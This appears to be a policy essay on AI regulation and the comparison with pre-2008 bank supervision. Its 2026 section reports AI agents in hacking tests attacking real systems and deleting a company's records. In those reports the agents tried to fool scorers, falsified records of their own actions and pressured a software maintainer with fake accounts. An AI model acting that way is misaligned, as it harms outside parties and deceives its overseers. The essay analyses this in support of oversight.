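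Hong Kong's AI rules don't yet match its pitch. The government said in early 2026 that it would keep relying on privacy, financial and consumer law (Wu and Fu, *Hong Kong’s emerging AI governance framework*), but by April it was exploring a dedicated AI law (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong exploring specific AI legislation in legal-framework review*). The city has still attracted AI money. Tong notes that by June shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu had risen 25-fold since their debut there in January, but access to Chinese companies explains that better than the city's legal standards do.

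Before 2008, investors paid a premium for foreign companies listed in New York, which is a precedent for using strict rules to attract business. In AI, the equivalent of those investors would be hospitals, banks and governments that want assurance before they buy. Mark Pestridge, an executive at the data-centre company Telehouse, told Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* that many boards were pausing large projects until they knew how British, European and American rules would differ. Telehouse has an interest in those projects going ahead, but his complaint is about uncertainty, which a government could end by passing a law or by credibly ruling one out.

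### Shopping among Europe's sandboxes

The AI Act also raises the hub problem on a smaller scale, among EU countries. It required each of them to have an AI sandbox by August 2026. A company that completes a trial in one country can sell across the single market, just as a bank with a British licence could once open branches throughout Europe. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that this could lead to "sandbox arbitrage", with companies choosing the country whose regulator interprets the Act most leniently.

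The Act tells makers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but regulators could reasonably disagree about how much testing that takes. Suppose the Dutch sandbox wanted a recruitment tool tested on applicants from ten ethnic groups and the Maltese one accepted three. A company could go to Malta, pay for less testing and sell the same tool in Amsterdam. Governments have a motive to be lenient. Ahern notes that countries moved early partly to look like attractive places to launch AI businesses.

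However, the Act limits how much a friendly country can offer. European sandboxes cannot relax the law, unlike the British trials, and leaving one with a good report does not create a legal presumption that the product complies. Companies that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith escape fines under the Act but may still have to compensate people they harm. Ahern thinks these limits, along with worries about confidentiality, may put companies off sandboxes altogether, because they can get the presumption by following the official technical standards instead.

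So the same feature that makes the arbitrage less dangerous also makes the sandboxes less useful. Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, to set common guidance quickly. The paper describes national preparations as of June 2025, before any AI sandbox could have built up much of a record, so the arbitrage is a prediction. Ahern also finds few empirical studies of whether financial sandboxes work, and reports that policymakers disagree on whether they increased competition.

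### Do rules move AI firms?

The best evidence on how European digital rules affect investment comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared the money that young technology companies raised in the EU and the United States before and after that date. An early version of their study found that, relative to what they expected from the American trend, Europe had about 18% fewer deals and the average deal raised about 40% less.

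The study compares changes in investment in Europe and America, so it can show a European shortfall even when European investment is growing. If European deals rose from 100 to 110 a month while American ones rose from 100 to 134, Europe would have 18% fewer deals than expected. The result is therefore sensitive to anything else that happened in 2018, including the boom in American venture capital. The study also covered only the first months of the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it.

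Another study found that about a third of apps in Google's app store disappeared after the GDPR and that launches of new ones fell by half. Users were probably better off without some of the lost apps. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that a strict law with high fixed costs hurts small companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly deterred small foreign companies but made little difference to large ones, and OpenAI and Google are large.

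The main European rules affecting large AI developers are conditions for selling in the European market. A company that sells in France must comply whether its staff work in Paris or San Francisco, so it cannot avoid these rules by keeping its offices out of Europe. If the rules drive large developers away, the effect should show up in which products they sell there.

| Product | First release | Reached the EU | Delay |
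|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple's AI features for iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

Rules clearly caused some of these delays. Ireland's data protection authority raised objections with Google and Meta, and Apple blamed an EU competition law. None of them blamed the AI Act, most of which did not yet apply. British users also had to wait for Sora, although their government was promoting its light-touch regulation. The products eventually arrived, though Meta's assistant had fewer features.

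In July 2024, Meta decided not to offer the EU its models that handle images, and blamed unpredictable regulators. It said it would release them in Britain, where the privacy law was almost identical. If that explanation is right, Meta was reacting more to how authorities applied the rules than to the rules themselves. A country could then attract products without changing its laws, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its supervisors were being clear or just lenient.

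AI firms have opened offices in countries with many different kinds of rules. In 2025 OpenAI announced offices in Munich, Seoul and Delhi, and Anthropic chose Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru, Paris and Munich. Both companies mainly cited customers. OpenAI said Germany had more ChatGPT users and paying subscribers than any other European country, and Anthropic said its revenue in the region had grown ninefold in a year. Most of these are sales offices, which follow demand. London has more research, but Google DeepMind's founders started the company there in 2010, long before any government had an AI policy.

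Companies' warnings about regulation are a poor guide to whether they will leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and by 2025 OpenAI had offices in Dublin, Paris and Brussels. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign but kept selling in Europe.

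Data centres are a better test, because a developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough power and sell it everywhere. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies decide where to train based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". It was responding to a consultation on copyright law, so it had an incentive to emphasise regulation. In April 2026 it paused Stargate UK, a planned British data-centre project, citing both energy costs and regulation.

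Some invented figures suggest that cheaper electricity is likely to matter more than lower compliance costs. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so moving it to a country where electricity costs £50 less per megawatt-hour saves about £44 million a year. A compliance team of 50 people at £200,000 each costs £10 million a year, and the company needs most of that team anyway if it sells in Europe. Copyright could matter more than both, since a copyright owner who wins a lawsuit may be able to stop the training.

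Little research isolates the effect of AI rules on where developers build, hire or train. The laws are recent, only a few companies train frontier models, and governments often change their rules, subsidies and power supply at the same time. The existing research supports a weak form of the claim that lighter rules attract business. It suggests that strict or unclear rules delay some products, deter some small companies and may influence where training happens. It gives little reason to think that a permissive country without power, chips or researchers will attract a leading developer.

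### Would cutting safeguards pay?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that deregulation fails even on its supporters' terms. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop safety oversight to win the AI race. He says this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more to a country's security than rushing with little oversight takes away.

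He disputes the first with figures from Stanford University. In a popular ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Ideas spread quickly because developers publish models, researchers change jobs and costs fall sharply. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. On this view, a country that gives up safeguards to move faster accepts lasting risks for a lead of a few months.

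These figures probably overstate how fast the gap closed. On one of the tests he cites, it shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3, but the best models were close to full marks, which leaves little room for a difference between their scores. A lead of months may also become more valuable as developers use their models to help build the next ones.

On the second assumption, Abiri collects cases in which regulation did little harm or even helped. Start-ups in the FCA's sandbox raised 15% more money. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set deadlines and made drug companies help pay for reviews. The drug example suggests that a well-funded regulator can be both strict and quick. The FSA, by contrast, was accommodating and had few staff.

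Other parts of his evidence are weaker. A survey that he presents as early data on AI regulation actually asked investors about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. IBM, which reported that better data governance had sped up its work, sells AI governance products. He cites China's rules to show that Chinese developers are regulated too, but those rules held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, which is a long time if leads last only months. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules slow companies down, and gives the example of the American bank reforms of 2010, which burdened small banks the most.

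Third, he argues that rivals soon get the same dangerous capabilities, so racing without safeguards spreads the means for cyberattacks and biological weapons. This matters more to the United States and China than to a country that wants data centres and jobs.

The best reply to Abiri rests on that difference. A hub needs companies, staff and tax revenue to stay, even if its models lose their lead, and those can last for decades once a cluster forms, as London's did. By Abiri's own figures, America attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, even as the quality of their models converged. If light rules had built the American cluster, they would have greatly benefited America. But Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who thinks Europe lags mainly because of its shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy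 and rigid labour markets. Loosening AI rules would not fix any of those.

Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, was less worried about AI companies leaving Britain than about them not selling there. After security incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026 revived calls for a law, he told the BBC on 6 December that regulating would be counterproductive if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Faisal 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He said no country could pass such a law alone, because the best models come first from the United States and then from China. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter 2026) reports that he rejected compulsory independent testing on the same grounds.

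This is a stronger argument for a medium-sized country than for a large one. A developer would lose far fewer customers by refusing to comply with British rules than by refusing to comply with European ones, which cover a market of 450 million people. So far, products have arrived in Europe months late. Britain, as a smaller market, might wait longer, and its firms would fall behind competitors that already had the newest models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned of the opposite risk, arguing that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

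Reynolds's argument also depends on what the law requires. Letting AISI test a model that a company already sends to American officials for testing would be a very small burden, and it seems unlikely that the company would give up the British market over that. It might do so if the law required it to delay a release for six months. Reynolds's own government had also not entirely accepted that one country cannot act. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

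## Summer and autumn 2026: AI agents break into real systems, and governments reconsider

The incidents that revived calls for a British AI law began as safety tests. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack by giving it a practice target, usually with the model's normal safeguards switched off. In July 2026 OpenAI ran such tests with tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

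Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents had impossible tasks because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records METR checked.

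Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published findings from a review of its own tests. It reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September it added a fourth case and an assessment of what had gone wrong. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

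| Model under test | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal Anthropic research model | Broke into outside accounts, and stopped when it concluded that they were real |
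| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task |

AISI also had an incident in July, while it was testing Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. Any rule on containing dangerous tests would therefore have to cover government testers as well as companies.

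### A warning or a crisis?

The damage was small compared with that of 2008. No government had to rescue a company or guarantee its debts, whereas Britain put £45.5 billion into RBS alone. The victims were companies that had no part in the tests, and the people whose data those companies held, and they presumably paid for most of the repairs themselves. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says AI agents have also gained access to government systems.

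The harm also fell on different people. RBS's lenders and shareholders had at least chosen to deal with RBS, but the company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted had no agreement with Anthropic. It was connected to the test only because it shared the fictional target's name.

In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's three investigators called it "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. The argument for less alarm is that the models were doing what a hacking test asks for, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

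Its own experiments only partly support that. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always correctly stated first that their surroundings were simulated.

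So "warning" seems the better word, but a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Northern Rock was also a warning, yet the FSA had changed little by the time RBS needed emergency loans a year later.

A market-access rule that takes effect when a company puts a model on sale would not have prevented these incidents, because they took place in testing and two of the models involved were internal.

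### Washington asks first and drafts a law later

The American government had begun to get involved before the break-ins. In May three large developers agreed to give officials early access to new models. The temporary ban on Anthropic's foreign users followed in June, and President Trump issued an executive order on frontier AI the same month.

Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the Trump administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). OpenAI had already limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

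Both accounts can be true. A developer may have no legal duty to ask permission and still find it unwise to refuse a government request, especially a few weeks after Anthropic lost its foreign users. But control through requests has no published standard, so companies can't know in advance what will satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted for safety or some other interest. Companies also have no formal decision to challenge in court.

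The Senate's negotiators want to put this on a legal footing. A draft bill had appeared in the House in June, and in September Reuters reported the terms that senators were discussing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises them:

- Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, which means designing their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
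- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe.
- The developer could challenge that decision in a federal court.
- The federal law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs its Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. They had not published any text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test their models.

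In May 2025, the House voted to stop states enforcing their own AI laws and offered little in their place. The new package pairs the override with a federal power that no American regulator has had over AI. Whether it would tighten the rules overall depends on which protections the states would lose. A narrow federal law on catastrophic risks could remove unrelated state protections against discrimination or fraud.

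California did not wait for Congress and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Unlike the other American measures, a lawsuit can make the developer pay for harm that has already happened. But it is slow, and it depends on a court accepting that the company should have foreseen what its agents did.

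### Britain reopens the question

On 4 September the chair of the UK House of Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking for an update on the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair also asked whether voluntary commitments from developers are still enough.

Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both Houses, published a broader report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that nobody co-ordinates them. It also complained that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to spot a danger. The 2023 white paper had chosen this arrangement.

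In a letter to the chair of the business committee on 23 September, the minister said he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He committed to very little, but he did not rule out a bill, and his predecessors had spent the previous winter explaining why there would be none.

In October ministers added a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the defences of essential services and was near the end of its passage. According to Smith, who opposes the clause, it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

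The clause applies to foreign developers through their British customers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. Britain would then act much like a host authority that puts conditions on a foreign bank because local people depend on it. A developer with no such customers would probably be outside the clause, and so would a model that only its developer can use.

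Smith objects as much to how late ministers introduced the clause as to its content. Parliament would have about one day to examine the first British law to regulate frontier developers directly. She also fears that the clause would delay the arrival of models that British companies need, including to find and fix security flaws.

### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had meanwhile begun its own inquiry. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

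Its November report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists ten gaps in the British framework. The right-hand column sets each one against the summer's break-ins.

| Gap the committee identified | Bearing on the break-ins |
|---|---|
| No definition of harms and acceptable risks | Developers decided for themselves which tests were too dangerous |
| No legal power to get access to models | AISI could test only what developers chose to send |
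| No independent check on safety claims | METR investigated because the companies invited it |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Direct, since every case was a failure of containment |
| No duty to show safety evidence before release | Little, since the harm happened during testing |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Direct, since Anthropic found a January break-in only in August |
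| No power to restrict or halt a model | Only the companies could decide to stop |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can undo | None, since neither company had published these models' weights |
| Weak liability and compensation | Victims had to rely on ordinary law |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Indirect, though former staff did give evidence |

The committee wants legislation on known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures. It still considered access to models a gap a month after ministers tabled their clause.

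Britain has the least power over containment, the most important gap here. The committee accepts that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British rule on containment would not have applied to OpenAI's research computers in America. It would apply to research in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but there the government would have the familiar fear that strict regulation at home drives work abroad.

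Compulsory reporting is more promising, because Britain can require any company that sells there to report a break-in wherever it happens. Reporting might stop another developer from making the same mistake, though it would not prevent the first incident.

### Seventeen days without early access

Jonathan Reynolds was answering calls like these when he warned on 6 December that a law might cost Britain access to frontier models. He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also said that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

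He was resisting considerable pressure. Constantin notes that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for pre-release testing to become the norm, and that Andy Burnham, prime minister since the summer, had told MPs that AI was at a tipping point.

Reynolds was talking about the models that British companies and public bodies buy. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that officials also feared AISI could lose its early access to American systems if the government created a new regulator. Through that access, AISI had found, among other things, that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test within five hours. Without such information, the government would know less about the risks it is supposed to manage.

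On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before sharing models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

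Washington dropped the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that developers could again send models to AISI without offending the administration. The interruption had lasted 17 days. The American request may not fully explain it, since Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

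The episode shows that AISI's access is fragile, but it is poor evidence that avoiding a law protects it, since Britain had no law on frontier models when the access stopped in September. In July, MPs on the science committee had warned that foreign governments could cut British scientists off from important technology "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Reynolds could fairly reply that Britain got its access back within three weeks because relations were good, and that a new regulator would give Washington a reason to be less generous next time.

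Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives some evidence of how much rules affect commercial access. Compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain, which has no AI law of its own, and 11% in the EU. That difference is modest given how much stricter the EU's rules are. But the additional releases affected might include the most useful models, and Britain's smaller market gives developers less reason to put up with rules.

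Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right that it has the legal power, but people disagree about how developers would respond. Developers' responses would be easier to predict if the United States passed the Senate's bill, because a British test would then add little to their burden.

The worry about access makes officials hold back, much as the FSA once did for fear that firms would accuse it of harming the City. Officials expect the complaint and restrain themselves without anyone having to threaten them. With AI they have another reason to hold back, because the institution that tests the models depends on the companies and the foreign government that a law might annoy.

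### Does AISI repeat the FSA's mistake?

The second of the five claims about the pre-2008 pattern was that supervisors come to rely on firms' own controls. British policy on frontier AI also relies on them, but for a different reason. The FSA chose to trust banks' managers even though it had strong powers over the banks, whereas AISI has no such powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI depends on goodwill, and only legislation can change that.

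In other respects AISI compares well. Its staff test the models directly, which is closer to reading a bank's loan files than to checking that the bank has a committee to review them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

But AISI's testers, however good, depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and have no power over a model they find unsafe. The business committee points out that this cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company disagrees with AISI's assessment. When any of these is missing, the public depends on the developer's own checks.

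Anthropic's published account is unusually good evidence of how those checks perform, because the company had little to gain from recording its own errors. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed a break-in. Staff found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting records to give to METR. They then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

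In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, meaning that the set-up had been wrong and the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One newly designed monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated, though other monitors would have caught it.

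This suggests that a competent and fairly candid company can get its first assessment wrong in its own favour, even with no sign of bad faith, and that the prospect of outsiders reading the records improved the search. The FSA's regulatory dividend largely assumed the opposite, that well-run firms needed less outside scrutiny.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to prepare for a future with less privileged access. Among other things, they suggest that it set standards and support government purchases to help Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that sell AI testing and certification. They cite figures of 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the industry, and a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If the two sums measure the same thing, the industry would have to grow by around 80% a year for five years.

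Like the Austrian and Hong Kong ideas, this hub strategy would attract business by being strict. It has an advantage over lax rules because customers for testing want a demanding tester. One risk, which Ireland's central bank illustrates, is that an institute with a duty to help an industry grow may hesitate to say that the industry's certificates are worthless. The paper acknowledges that the role would need a deliberate political decision to widen AISI's remit.

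### Examiners in residence

Developers have begun to offer oversight that resembles bank supervision more closely than AISI's testing does. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the resident examiners that American regulators keep in large banks.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says each will work within an agreed scope. These arrangements differ considerably from bank supervision.

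| | Examiners at a large American bank | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they have access | The law requires it | The company agreed | The company agreed |
| Can they order changes? | Yes | No | No |
| Do they publish findings? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| What the company can hold back | Very little from examiners | Can require narrow redactions, but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

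American bank examiners can force banks to act, but the law keeps most of their findings confidential. Assessors at AI companies can't force changes, though they can publish what they find. Publication may put quite strong pressure on a company that depends on its customers' trust. It would have been less useful with RBS, because the first critical report might have driven investors away and caused the failure the examiner wanted to prevent.

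The investigation at OpenAI shows how such access works in practice. METR's researchers spent six days on site over three visits and read or analysed about 1,300 records. OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope, which excluded a later break-in to its own systems. It could remove any non-public information from the report and limited it to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000 for its experiments. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

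OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed parts of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. The FSA had similarly amended its letter to RBS's board at Fred Goodwin's request, but METR told its readers about the changes.

More unusually, METR disclosed that its need for good relations with developers had affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its main conclusions. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Air accident investigators don't face this difficulty, because an airline cannot refuse to be investigated.

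METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress is unlikely to make anyone safer. But readers outside the company have to trust METR's estimate without seeing that evidence. A bank examiner's confidential findings go to a public authority that can act on them, whereas no public authority was entitled to see what Anthropic removed.

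## Where the comparison with banking holds for frontier AI, and where it fails

Before 2008, bankers usually knew more about their own risks than the officials who supervised them. This gap in knowledge is one of six challenges that Paech and Cohen (2026) trace from banking to the digital economy in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, an OECD working paper. The left-hand column of the table lists their challenges. The examples beside them do not come from the paper.

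| Challenge | In banking before 2008 | In frontier AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms know more than supervisors | Iceland's supervisors did not know who the banks' largest borrowers were | No public authority was entitled to see what Anthropic redacted |
| Recognising risk to the whole system | The FSA watched banks one at a time | Many businesses depend on the same few models |
| Keeping rules up to date | Capital rules treated guarantees to conduits as almost riskless | Rules for products on sale miss agents in testing |
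| Acting before practices harden | Banks had built up $1.24 trillion of conduits | The EU exempts high-risk systems deployed before its new deadlines |
| Making rules effective | Lehman used Repo 105 to flatter its accounts | AISI can find a danger but cannot stop a release |
| Co-ordinating across borders | Britain relied on Iceland to judge Landsbanki's solvency | No common minimum standard exists |

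The paper draws on eighteen case studies, according to Paech's university, the LSE, covering the crisis of 2008 to 2010 and the later growth of digital finance. Case studies are good at explaining how something went wrong, but they can't show how often the same conditions caused no trouble. All eighteen come from finance, so the claim that AI will run into the same difficulties is an inference, though a reasonable one. Paech and Cohen think the digital version will be harder because technology changes faster, algorithms are opaque, companies work across several industries at once, and it takes less time for early choices to become difficult to reverse.

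In his summary of the paper, Paech says regulators could hardly see a shadow-banking sector with some $60 trillion in assets. That figure covers nearly all finance outside banks, including ordinary investment funds, so it is many times larger than the assets of the conduits that lost their funding in August 2007. His lesson, which does not depend on the figure, is that governments have to make firms report their risks before a crisis, because nobody has time to collect the data during one.

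With frontier AI, reporting would close only part of the gap. METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. A government with full access to Anthropic's records would share much of that uncertainty. AIG's managers also failed to understand their risks, but a careful outsider could have read the written terms of AIG's contracts.

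### An aim that everyone shares

Paech argues that after 2008, financial supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability. Digital regulators have no such common aim, because governments disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and technical work cannot settle those disagreements. He recommends binding co-operation where interests coincide and tolerance of differences elsewhere.

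In finance, that agreement came late, since the FSA had no separate stability objective until 2010. Agreement may also be easier to reach on frontier AI than on digital regulation as a whole, because no government wants criminals to get help with a biological weapon, whatever its views on privacy. But governments also want to lead in AI. A country seldom gains when a large foreign bank collapses, because its own banks have probably lent to that bank, but many people in Washington and Beijing would be glad to see the other side's AI developers fall behind.

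### What medicines and climate add

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, commissioned experts to study UK rules on medicines, finance and carbon emissions through interviews and workshops, and drew lessons for AI from all three. Looking beyond finance helps to separate what is specific to banking from what happens in regulated industries generally.

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said Britain should not "rush to regulate" AI before understanding it. The institute replies that regulators often need legal powers to collect the evidence that ministers are waiting for. Its example is the Climate Change Act 2008, which replaced voluntary government targets that had achieved little. Parliament passed the Act without a disaster to prompt it, showing that tighter rules do not always need a crisis. But the parties were in rare agreement at the time. That agreement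 has since broken down, and the system the Act created has come under pressure.

The institute also doubts that regulators can both promote an industry and police it. Britain's medicines regulator has had a duty to consider the country's attractiveness to drug companies since 2021. The institute reports that about two-thirds of medicines given faster approval are no better than existing alternatives, and that such medicines have more safety problems. These findings are better evidence about fast approval than about the duty, since regulators were approving some drugs quickly long before 2021.

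The institute describes British financial deregulation between the 1960s and 1980s as a race to the bottom that helped London grow and eventually made it less stable. In its own chronology, though, Parliament put bank regulation into statute in 1979 and extended it in 1987, so written law was growing while supervision stayed light. A government could likewise publish a new AI law and keep supervision light.

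### What moves

A bank that wants a looser rule can book a loan in another office without moving its staff. An AI developer's business has three parts that can be in different countries.

| What could move | What the developer needs | What the old location loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips and electricity, which it can rent | Investment, but few permanent jobs |
| Research staff | Visas, and people willing to go | Skilled jobs, tax and know-how |
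| Nothing, because it sells online | A website and a way to take payment | Nothing, since it was never there |

Training is the nearest equivalent of a booking. Researchers in London can run a training job on computers in Texas, and the developer can copy the resulting files to another country within hours. A government with strict rules on training may therefore drive away data centres but keep most of the researchers, and so lose fewer jobs than ministers fear. The rules may also achieve less than ministers hope because, as the Getty ruling suggests, a developer can train a model abroad and still sell it in the country.

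An AI model's abilities move with its files. The risk of a bank's loan to a Cork developer, by contrast, depends on property in Cork, which the Irish authorities can inspect wherever the bank books the loan.

### Who can shut it out

A host authority can refuse a foreign bank a licence before the bank takes its first deposit. The EU's AI Act gives Europe comparable power over foreign developers, because the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, wherever its head office is. Paech favours such conditions on market access because they give host countries some leverage over firms they could not otherwise reach.

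That leverage is weak when the developer isn't selling anything. The Act does not count a model as on the market while its maker uses it only for internal work that is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise at this stage. A misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, might keep running inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that tests on a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in this argument, as it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and later became one of OpenAI's four assessors. But the dates of the summer's break-ins support the argument.

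Published weights are also hard to shut out. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had already published the model's weights, so Italians could still run a copy on their own computers or use one hosted by someone else. A bank branch, by contrast, stops taking deposits when the host country closes it. European law applies to a developer that publishes weights in Europe, but a developer with no European sales has little to lose by ignoring a fine, and paying it would not retrieve the copies.

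### What anyone can measure

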